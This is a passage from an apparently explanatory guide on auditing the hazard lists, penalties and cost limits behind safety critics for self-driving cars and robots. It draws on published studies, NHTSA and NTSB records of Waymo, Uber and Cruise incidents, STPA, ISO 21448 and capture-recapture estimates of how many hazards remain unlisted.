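The failed test shows that the return can't be used to judge whether the car should be on the road, since a car that crashed halfway through every trip would average 49 points and a parked car would average 0. The failure is not evidence that CaRL drives badly. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL only in simulation and did not propose it for real roads. A developer who reused the reward for a real car would need a separate standard for collisions.

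The discount factor also affects how much a penalty counts. Knox and colleagues leave it out of their test, but CaRL is trained with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, so a penalty one minute ahead counts for only 0.24% of its full value. An auditor needs to know the discount factor and the length of a step as well as the penalty.

### Rewards with random prices

In self-play, one policy controls all the traffic in the simulator and learns from every vehicle's experience. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained such a policy at Apple over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). They gave each vehicle its own random weights for collisions, red lights and other events, and included those weights in the policy's input. Some vehicles drove cautiously, while others tended to run red lights. The policy averaged more than 3 million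 kilometres between incidents in simulation.

Sisask and colleagues followed this design. They draw the weight for running a red light at random from the same range as the collision weight C, 0 to 1. At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a collision is twice its weight, so a quarter of the vehicles are penalized more for running a red light than for hitting another car. They do this to fill the simulator with varied drivers, which is a reasonable aim, but there is no single penalty to test until the developer chooses weights for the finished car. The auditor should run the indifference test on those weights and ask who chose them.

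*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a simpler self-play reward. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision. If a crashed car never reaches its goal, p is 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 0.43, or one collision every 1.25 trip lengths. However, the simulator lets cars continue after a crash, so a car that hits something once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for staying parked.

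Better penalties would not solve every problem with these policies. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, which covers only goals, collisions and leaving the road, with a complex one that adds terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Cars trained with either reward seldom caused collisions among copies of themselves, but this did not hold in traffic that followed a standard rule-based model. An auditor should therefore check collision rates in unfamiliar traffic as well as the penalties.

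### One limit for all hazards or one for each

Some developers limit how often a hazard may occur instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward, which makes the accepted risk easier to see. The limit of 0.01 in the earlier example allows one crash per hundred runs, or one per 1,000 km if each run is a 10 km trip. Allowing only one crash per million kilometres would require a limit of 0.00001.

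The calculation works only if the limit covers a single hazard. *SafeVLA* defines a separate limit for each hazard in its formal problem statement, but applies a single limit to the total during training. Each violation adds 1 to that total, so a bumped corner counts as much as a falling knife.

Zhang and colleagues also published the average cost per run for each of their five hazards, which shows differences that a single limit on the total can hide. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which trains only for task success. Zhang and colleagues set the limit on total cost at 20% of FLaRe's, and the table applies the same percentage to each hazard separately.

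| Hazard | FLaRe | SafeVLA | 20% limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.790 | 0.535 | 1.558 | Yes |
| Blind spot | 3.730 | 1.090 | 0.746 | No |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.004 | No |
| Fragile collection | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.050 | Yes |
| Critical point | 0.220 | 0.055 | 0.044 | No |
| Total | 12.010 | 1.770 | 2.402 | Yes |

SafeVLA meets the limit on the total but would miss three of the five separate limits. Violations involving dangerous equipment more than tripled, from about one in 50 runs with FLaRe to one in 15 with SafeVLA. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five hazards. That is true compared with the model they started from (0.218 for dangerous equipment), but not compared with FLaRe. These events are rare, so chance may explain some of the increase. SafeVLA also wasn't trained to meet separate limits, and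 might have met them if it had been.

Corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's total. A robot that avoided both could commit the other three kinds of violation almost five times as often as FLaRe and still stay within the overall limit.

Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for clarity, but they point out that severity depends on the setting, since broken glass matters more in a laboratory than a dropped cup does at home. Their method would also accept weighted costs. If a falling knife cost 100 and a bumped corner cost 1, a total limit of 2.402 would allow a knife to fall in about one run in 42, if nothing else went wrong. With weights, more minor hazards must be avoided to offset a serious one, but the limit still allows that trade.

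With separate limits, each hazard has its own multiplier λ, so doing well on one hazard can't make up for exceeding the limit on another. But strict limits on rare events are hard to check. The table's limit for dangerous equipment is one violation in 250 runs, and a tester needs about 750 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is below that. It may also be impossible to meet all the limits at once, in which case the robot may stop doing its task. A practical compromise is to give the most serious hazards their own limits and let minor ones, such as scuffed furniture, share one.

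The same problem can occur in a safety critic. If the failure label is 1 for both a bumped corner and a falling knife, the critic predicts only the chance that one or the other will happen. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 would then allow both a 4% risk of bumping a corner and a 4% risk of dropping a knife. To set a lower threshold for the knife, the developer needs a separate critic, or at least a separate output, for it.

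## Comparing the list with accidents and recalls

Inventories and price checks start from what a simulator already contains, so they are a poor way to find a danger that nobody connected with it has considered. Accident records come from outside the simulator, which makes them a good starting point for a reference list of hazards that the auditor compiles independently and then compares with the simulator's own.

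### Building the reference list

1. Collect the records. For driving in the United States, these include crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, recall filings, federal investigations, orders from state regulators, traffic citations and complaints. For robots, they include workplace accident reports and hospital injury data.
2. Copy down what happened in the words of the source, with the date and the software version.
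3. Rewrite the event as a hazard. Give the harmful outcome and the circumstances separate entries.
4. Check whether the hazard could occur in the operating domain. If it couldn't, keep the entry and write down the reason.
5. Stage the event in the simulator and mark the result.

Each hazard is marked absent, uncosted, unsampled or unobservable, as defined earlier, or covered if none of these applies. A hazard can have two marks, since a rare event can also be hard to see.

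Different kinds of records reveal different hazards. A company crash report led to the federal investigation described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), while news coverage led to the one described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo later recalled its software over school-bus events that involved no collisions, so an auditor who searched only crash reports would have missed them.

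Recalls can also arrive late. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers Waymo cars that hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The first of the 16 reported collisions happened in December 2022, 29 months before the filing, and Waymo had finished replacing the software by the end of 2024. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, without specifying which, so the filing doesn't establish whether the barriers were hard to see. It also doesn't describe the simulator.

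### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found in its final report in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

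Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay to keep the car from braking for false alarms, which left 0.2 seconds. The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

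Every driving simulator's hazard list probably includes a car hitting a person, so an auditor who recorded only that outcome would mark the Uber crash as covered. The circumstances need their own entries: a person crossing where the map shows no crosswalk, a person pushing something that changes their outline, and an object whose classification changes as the car approaches. The simulator may never produce any of these, even though it would penalise the collision.

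This is unusually direct evidence of an omission, because the investigators examined the design. But they found the omission in the car's software, so we can't tell whether Uber's simulator lacked such pedestrians or included them without the car learning to handle them.

### The 2023 Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

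Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, but here it is hazardous because the car moves while a person is underneath it. A critic can't learn this from a simulator that stops at the first impact. In the CaRL training described earlier, a collision ends the run, so the policy gets no experience of what to do next.

The failure-probability critic has a similar limitation even if the run continues. Once the car has hit someone, I(s) is 1, and the equation gives Q = 1 for every action:

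Q(s, stay still) = Q(s, pull over) = 1

The critic rates both actions as equally bad, so a filter that picks the action with the lowest Q won't favor staying still. The developer needs a second failure label for further injury after an impact, with its own critic or output.

Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change how they responded after a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A hazard that rare could easily be missing from a year of test driving. However, the filing concerned the released system, and Cruise's simulator may have included a person under a car.

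### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release in August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes determined that the car was in the school bus's way and moved the car forward to clear the path.

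A hazard list could sensibly include both "passes a stopped school bus" and "blocks a priority vehicle", and an auditor could correctly mark each one as covered after staging it alone. These separate tests would miss a fault that appears only when the two rules conflict, so the auditor should also stage pairs of hazards in which avoiding one makes the other more likely.

The wording of each entry also matters. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that "failed to stop and remain stopped". A simulator that checks only whether the car came to a halt would miss a car that stopped but then moved again too soon.

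Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault. It finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. By then Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents, according to a message to Waymo from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office. The Robot Report reports that, according to the district, five of the incidents came after Waymo gave assurances that software updates would solve the problem.

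A later incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A simulator leaves out the hazard of a wrong human answer if it has no remote assistant or has one who always answers correctly.

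On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified in its earlier investigation happened after the remedy date. This is a good reason to doubt the remedy, but it doesn't prove the cars became worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the remedy was much longer, and the comparison also depends on how many school buses the cars met in each period. At least one later incident also involved the remote assistant's mistake, which the recalled fault doesn't explain.

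These records show that the released system, including its human support, mishandled school buses. Waymo may still have included thousands of school buses in its simulations, but it hasn't published the hazard list that would show whether it did.

The evidence also depends on whether anyone recorded the hazard. The bus in the January incident had cameras to record vehicles that passed its stop arm, but few other hazards have cameras set up to record them. Delivery robots, for example, could block kerb ramps many times before anyone with the power to act heard about it.

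### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's first recall for freeway construction zones came in June 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in April six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction.

In the NHTSA filing, Waymo says the cars wrongly prioritised other dangers on the freeway, didn't recognise the roadworks, or both. If a car can't recognise the roadworks, it may need better sensors or more training examples. If it recognises them but treats something else as more dangerous, the developer needs to check the penalties assigned to each hazard in training.

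An invented example shows how the second problem could arise in a simulator that includes construction zones. Suppose workers are present in 1 of every 20 simulated closures, and a car that enters an occupied closure hits somebody 1 time in 10. If only collisions count as failures, the risk of entering is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If braking hard for the cones carries a 0.01 risk of a rear-end collision, the critic will rate entering the closed lane as safer than braking. A separate penalty for entering a closed lane would change that rating.

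Waymo updated its software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down in them. The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

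California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The restriction remains until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. The company was still working on a remedy when it filed a new recall on 19 November.

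One of the incidents behind the restriction involved a traffic break rather than cones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a Waymo car that tried to pass highway patrol officers on Highway 280 as they conducted the break. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that crews can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

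If the auditor had listed "construction zone" as a single entry, a simulator with rows of cones could have passed. The records suggest a broader outcome, in which the car enters a stretch of road that people believe is free of traffic. The circumstances include a sign at a ramp, cones beside a lane that looks open, and police cars with no sign or cone in sight.

The repeated incidents are strong evidence that the released system had a persistent weakness, but that weakness could have had several causes. The simulator may have had no closures, too few of them, closures that looked unlike real ones, or closures with a low penalty. Neither the recall filings nor the DMV's statement shows which of these was the case.

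### Hand signals and flooded roads

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

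The entry for the reference list could be "the car stops obeying an officer who is out of sight". A critic that receives only the current camera image can't detect this hazard, because the image doesn't show that an officer stood there two seconds ago. A critic that also receives the previous few seconds could learn it. To stage the event, the auditor needs a lorry or a bus to pass between the car and the officer, because the problem won't appear in a simulator where officers always stand in plain view. Again, the recall concerns the released cars. Waymo may have trained them on hidden officers and still had a fault elsewhere in the software.

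Waymo has also recalled cars over flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, an empty car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on.

The car detected the flood, so its sensors were not the obvious problem. The simulator might not have included water deep enough to make a car lose control, or the penalty for driving into it might have been too small. Alternatively, Waymo might have simulated floods well but set a poor rule for when to stop.

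On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix. A developer can deal with a missing hazard this way, by shrinking the operating domain, without changing the simulator. The reference list should still keep the flood entry, because forecasts and maps can be wrong and the restriction may later end.

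### Marking the cases against one simulator

Waymo's simulator is private, but anyone can provisionally mark the same cases using the public documentation for CARLA leaderboard 2.0. An auditor would confirm each mark by staging the event in the version the developer used.

| Hazard from the records | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a person who pushes a bicycle across the road | Absent | The standard catalogue has pedestrians and cyclists, but nobody pushing a bicycle |
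| Moving off with a person under the car | Uncosted | The collision has a penalty, but dragging has none of its own |
| Leaving a stopped school bus too early | Absent | There is no school bus with a working stop arm |
| Entering a coned-off lane without touching a cone | Uncosted | Construction sites appear, but the penalties are for collisions and other infractions |
| Ignoring an officer who is briefly out of sight | Absent | No scenario includes an officer directing traffic |
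| Driving into deep water | Absent | Rain changes how the road looks, not how the car moves |
| Hitting a chain across the lane | Unsampled | Hitting a fixed object has a penalty, but no scenario stretches a chain across the road |

The leaderboard's scenarios cover none of the seven events in the table, but they include many common conflicts, such as cars that run red lights and pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the leaderboard omits most road hazards. The seven events were difficult enough to cause a death, an injury or a recall in systems far more advanced than most users of CARLA will build. The table suggests what a developer would need to add before using the leaderboard's scenarios to train a critic for real streets.

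### How a safer fleet can still be an "imminent hazard"

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) discusses the company's safety record alongside California's description of its freeway driving as an "imminent hazard". Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Both statements can be true because they are about different things.

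Waymo's figure counts injuries from every kind of crash, so a large drop in common crashes, such as those caused by distraction, can hide an increase in a rare kind. In an invented example, human drivers have 200 serious-injury crashes over a certain distance, 2 of them in construction zones. A robotaxi fleet has 14 over the same distance, 6 of them in construction zones. The fleet has 93% fewer serious-injury crashes overall but three times as many in construction zones.

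The California incidents would not appear in such a count. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events behind its November recall, and the DMV acted on the risk to workers before anyone was hurt. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering is safe. Even if the entries were independent, they would be consistent with a collision rate of up to about 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater than that because entries by cars that follow one another into the same closure are not independent.

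A fleet can also repeat one mistake many times. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may read it correctly. Waymo's cars run the same software, and seven of them entered closed lanes on 18 May.

Averages also change slowly. Waymo's safety record covers well over 100 million miles and many software versions. The school-bus fault appeared with one release, which was in wide use for about two months before the update, so the fault could not have changed the overall figure much even if it had caused several injuries.

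The audit should still include the comparison with human drivers. In the Austin incident, a Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the stopped bus. A regulator that looked only at the Waymo car would miss how often people make the same mistake. The injury record helps show whether replacing human drivers would reduce harm overall, and the reference list helps identify the people who might be worse off.

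### Hospital records as test cases for robots

Household robots have not been in use long enough to produce a comparable set of accidents. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore started from injuries that happened without robots. Their paper, *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025), introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether the AI models that direct robots recognise undesirable situations and actions.

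Part of the benchmark comes from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, run by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. About 100 hospitals supply records of emergency-room visits, which include the patient's age, the injury, the product involved and a short account of what happened. The researchers used language models to turn such accounts into situations that a robot might face. The model being tested must then judge whether an action would be acceptable.

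For example, an injury record might describe a two-year-old who pulled a kettle's cord and scalded an arm. A test case based on that record could have someone ask a robot to leave a full, hot kettle at the edge of a worktop while a toddler plays nearby. The model should recognise the danger, even though the robot would touch nobody and the injury would happen after the robot had left.

An auditor can use the same record to check a reference list, but also has to check whether the simulator can reproduce the accident. The simulator needs a child who can reach for the cord, a kettle that can fall, water that can scald, and a cost function that links the injury to where the robot put the kettle. Safety-CHORES has no people, so the auditor would mark the hazard absent. A high ASIMOV score wouldn't change that mark, because ASIMOV tests a model's judgement of a described situation, while a safety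 critic has to detect the danger from sensor data and rank the robot's possible movements.

Hospital records also leave out near misses, most minor injuries and property damage, because they include only injuries that brought someone to an emergency room. They predate household robots, so they can't include accidents in which a robot falls on someone when its battery fails, closes its gripper on a child's fingers, or stops on the stairs during a fire.

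The records also reflect the mistakes people make. Adults rarely pour bleach into a glass when they mean to pour milk, so few records would describe it, but a robot that identifies bottles by shape might do it regularly. The auditor can fill some of these gaps with the robot-specific hazards in ISO 13482 and with accident reports from factories and warehouses, though industrial robots usually work around trained adults rather than toddlers.

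### Updating the list

Each new incident should go on the reference list even if its cause is unknown. The auditor can enter the outcome and circumstances at once, stage the event, and correct the entry when investigators publish their findings. The list should also include incidents at other companies. A developer of delivery robots could learn from the Cruise crash that its robot needs a rule for what to do when someone is trapped underneath.

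The auditor should then vary the event. After the school-bus recall, the obvious test is a bus with its stop arm out. Useful variants include a bus behind a lorry, a bus with a broken lamp, a bus on the far side of a wide road, and a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer. If the developer adds only the exact incident, the critic may learn only that street and that bus.

An entry should stay open until evidence from real use supports the fix. Suppose a fleet used to leave 1 in 200 school-bus stops too early. The developer would need about 600 correct stops in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below that level. If another incident occurs, the auditor should reopen the entry and check whether the new incident has the same cause.

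New software should be tested against the whole list again, even when no new incident has occurred. Waymo's features for avoiding priority vehicles existed before August 2025, but they caused trouble at school buses only after a different part of the software changed. Waymo's engineers found the first known case by monitoring the fleet, though the company hasn't disclosed whether its Critic flagged it.

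For each entry, the auditor should record the date of the first known event, the date the hazard was added to the list, and whether it was a new kind or a repeat. If new kinds keep appearing as fast as they did a year ago, many more are probably still missing, and the auditor can use these dates to estimate how many.

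## Searching for unlisted hazards and estimating how many remain

Accident records contain only dangers that have already caused trouble, so researchers often use computers to search for others. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of corner cases, the rare, high-risk situations that self-driving cars handle badly. Of these studies, 87 identified or generated corner cases. Those that identified them usually ran a search algorithm inside a simulator, changing details such as speeds and positions until the car failed.

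This kind of search is good at finding unsampled hazards because it can quickly reach situations that ordinary training might never produce. It can't find absent hazards, and it misses uncosted ones. People have to find those by thinking about the machine and its surroundings without relying on the simulator's categories, and then estimate how many they have missed.

### STPA step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) puts that thinking in a fixed order. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it from the idea that safety is a control problem, so an accident can happen even when no part has broken. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a growing number of losses involve parts that each work as designed but interact badly. In Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses made the cars drive past one.

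Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method for policies trained by reinforcement learning. They tried it on a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest. Ordinary STPA has five steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. For the drone, the losses are death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed mission. The hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, not reaching the target, and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre. Each hazard must be a state of the whole system, so "a motor fails" and "strong wind" don't qualify. The analysts then turn hazards into constraints, such as staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.
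2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. It can include people, such as a remote operator.
3. Take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen. A drone might turn too late because of a slow sensor, for example.
5. Write requirements that would prevent the unsafe actions.

In the third step, analysts ask the same four questions about every action. The table shows the answers for the drone's obstacle avoidance, alongside accidents and recalls described earlier.

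| How the action could be unsafe | Forest drone | Self-driving taxi |
|---|---|---|
| The machine doesn't act | Takes no avoiding action near an obstacle | Doesn't stop for deep water |
| It acts when it shouldn't | Swerves when nothing is there | Pulls over with a person underneath |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | Starts to avoid a tree too late | Drives on while a school bus is still loading |
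| It stops too soon or continues too long | Steers too weakly to keep its distance | Stops obeying an officer who is briefly out of sight |

The questions fit the taxi cases well, but matching an accident to a question afterwards is much easier than thinking of the accident beforehand. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a more practical test at Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects and concluded that an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was also made in hindsight and concerns online services instead of robots, but it suggests that a small team can get useful results.

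### What RL-STPA found

A learned policy has no separate parts to put in a control diagram, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into phases instead: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They trained one policy on the whole mission for 20 million steps and then tested obstacle avoidance on its own under different conditions. With a single tree in the way, the drone's success rate depended heavily on the wind:

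| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. The drone also broke the 0.25-metre rule in still air, although it got past the single tree on all 20 flights. A test that counted only successful flights would have missed this.

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that training had included too little wind, so an auditor would mark strong wind as unsampled. They also added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, which suggests that training had penalized close passes too little or not at all. They then planned to train for another 3 million steps at each wind level, but they haven't published the results. The study is therefore evidence that the method finds weaknesses, but how much the repairs help is still unknown.

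They also concluded that the drone is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. The evidence for this limit is weak. Even 20 flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. If the drone also made 20 flights at 4.5 metres per second, the single failure at that wind speed is consistent with a rate of up to 22%.

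The results of STPA depend on who does it. The first loss listed for the drone is death or injury, but none of the three hazards clearly covers a parcel falling on a pedestrian. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding every way a loss could happen.

Replacing the control diagram with mission phases can also hide the people involved. In the January school-bus incident, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. An ordinary STPA diagram would include that assistant, but a list of driving phases might not. An auditor who uses *RL-STPA* should also draw the ordinary diagram, with the learned policy as a single box.

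### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for dangers that arise when a car works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers call this subject safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. The examples in the table are invented.

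| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car crosses an empty junction on a dry day | The developer knows that low sun can hide a red light from the camera |
| Unknown | The car copes with a kind of trailer that nobody considered | The car mistakes a kind of trailer that nobody considered for open road |

The developer tries to shrink both hazardous groups. For known hazards, the developer can improve the car or restrict where it drives. To find unknown ones, the developer looks for triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. Each one found becomes a known scenario and goes into a catalogue.

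In this standard, "known" means known to people. A developer can list deep water in its catalogue and still train a critic in a simulator that has no deep water. An auditor should therefore stage every known hazardous scenario in the simulator and give it one of the four marks used for the reference list.

The search may also take too long to be practical. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are many rare triggering events, finding enough of them may cost more than a developer can afford. For example, two cars might each meet an unknown hazard once every 10,000 km, on average:

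- The first car has a single unknown hazard. It will almost certainly appear within 100,000 km of testing, and the developer can fix it.
- The second car has 1,000 unknown hazards, each of which occurs once every 10 million km. After a million kilometres of testing, the developer will have found about 95 of them. Fixing all 95 only improves the average to one unknown hazard every 11,000 km.

Both developers could truthfully report that they had fixed every hazard they found. To tell the two cars apart, an auditor needs to know how often the same hazards come up again. Two of the estimates described below also rely on this frequency.

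### People and language models as hazard finders

Language models can draft a hazard list in minutes. Most studies measure whether the entries are correct. *HAZOP* (hazard and operability study) is an older method in which a team considers how each part of a process could depart from its intended behaviour. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that models wrote were valid. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one study in which 64% of a model's answers contained useful information, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported high accuracy when models completed parts of real STPA analyses.

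None of these figures measures how many hazards a model leaves out, which matters more to an auditor looking for gaps. A list could be entirely correct and still omit half the hazards. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides, comes closer by comparing ChatGPT's analysis of a satellite with one by human practitioners. ChatGPT missed some of the practitioners' entries in every attempt. The comparison covered only one system and used a model that is now old.

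The largest comparison with human experts, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers a narrower task. It used 3,000 cases from industrial car projects, all about a car that accelerates when it shouldn't. Nine models received the malfunction and a driving situation, then described what could happen and who could be hurt. Another model scored their answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with those of certified safety engineers.

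Given three worked examples, the models scored 0.956 to 0.999 at identifying the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the accident would unfold was only 0.200. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, and the model described a rear-end collision on a straight road. Wu and colleagues treat this as a failure to keep important context. However, the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope, so part of the low score may reflect details that the model never received.

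The models were also poor at rating risk. Asking them to write out their reasoning raised the share of cases they wrongly put in the lowest risk class, a serious error, from 14.9% to 41.0%. Newer models may do better on all of these tasks, but *SAFARI* supplies the malfunction, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find hazards nobody has mentioned.

The order in which people and models work may matter as much as the model's ability. Siddique argues that engineers who see a model's list first tend to check its entries instead of looking for other hazards, and doubt their own ideas if they aren't on the list. For a robot that cares for elderly people, a model might list collisions and mechanical failures, and the engineers might then never consider how someone with dementia would react to the robot.

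Siddique's argument is mainly theoretical, and the claim that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking is an estimate. Some related evidence comes from a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities. Siddique recommends that people and models list hazards separately and compare their lists afterwards, or that people finish their own list before asking a model for gaps. Working separately takes little extra effort and lets an auditor estimate how many hazards both lists missed.

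### Capture–recapture with two teams

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up again, the second batch probably contains about half of all the fish. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Webster and Kemp (2012) trace the method to an 1896 study of Danish fish and point out that it works for any search by two or more people.

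Suppose two independent teams list the hazards of a delivery robot. The first team finds 24 and the second finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 24, or half. If it found half of all the hazards, its 20 entries are half of 40:

total = 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

Together the teams have 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different hazards, so about 8 remain unlisted.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. The Chapman formula, a common correction for small samples, adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives 25 × 21 ÷ 13 − 1 = 39.4. The usual 95% range around that figure is about 30 to 48. Since the teams have already found 32 hazards, 0 to 16 could remain. The auditor should report this range as well as the estimate of 8.

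The estimate also depends on the teams being independent. Suppose both teams took the same safety course, which taught them to look for the same things, and 16 hazards appear on both lists:

total = 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

The teams now have 28 different hazards between them, and the formula gives an estimate of only 2 remaining. The result looks better even though the robot is the same and the teams have found fewer hazards. Two copies of one language model would be an extreme case, since they would probably produce nearly the same list. Lists from a human team and a model can also overlap too much if both draw on the same published standards.

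Even if the teams work independently, the formula can underestimate the total when some hazards are much harder to find than others. Suppose a robot has 20 obvious hazards and 30 obscure ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team lists 18 + 3 = 21 hazards, and 16.5 appear on both lists. The formula gives 21 × 21 ÷ 16.5 = 26.7. The teams have found 25.5 between them, which suggests that about one remains, but the true average is 24.5. Hazards that neither team could think of don't affect the estimate.

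The formula can also overestimate the number of hazards. If one team consists of engineers and the other of wheelchair users, they may notice such different things that only 4 hazards appear on both lists. The formula then gives 120, which is probably too high. But the teams have found 40 different hazards, more than in either of the other examples. An auditor should choose teams that will find the most hazards, even if this makes the estimate less reliable.

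Somebody also has to decide which entries on the two teams' lists describe the same hazard. One team might write "enters a construction zone" and the other "enters a lane closed by police". Counting these as one hazard raises the overlap and lowers the estimate of how many hazards remain, so the auditor should set the matching rules before seeing the lists.

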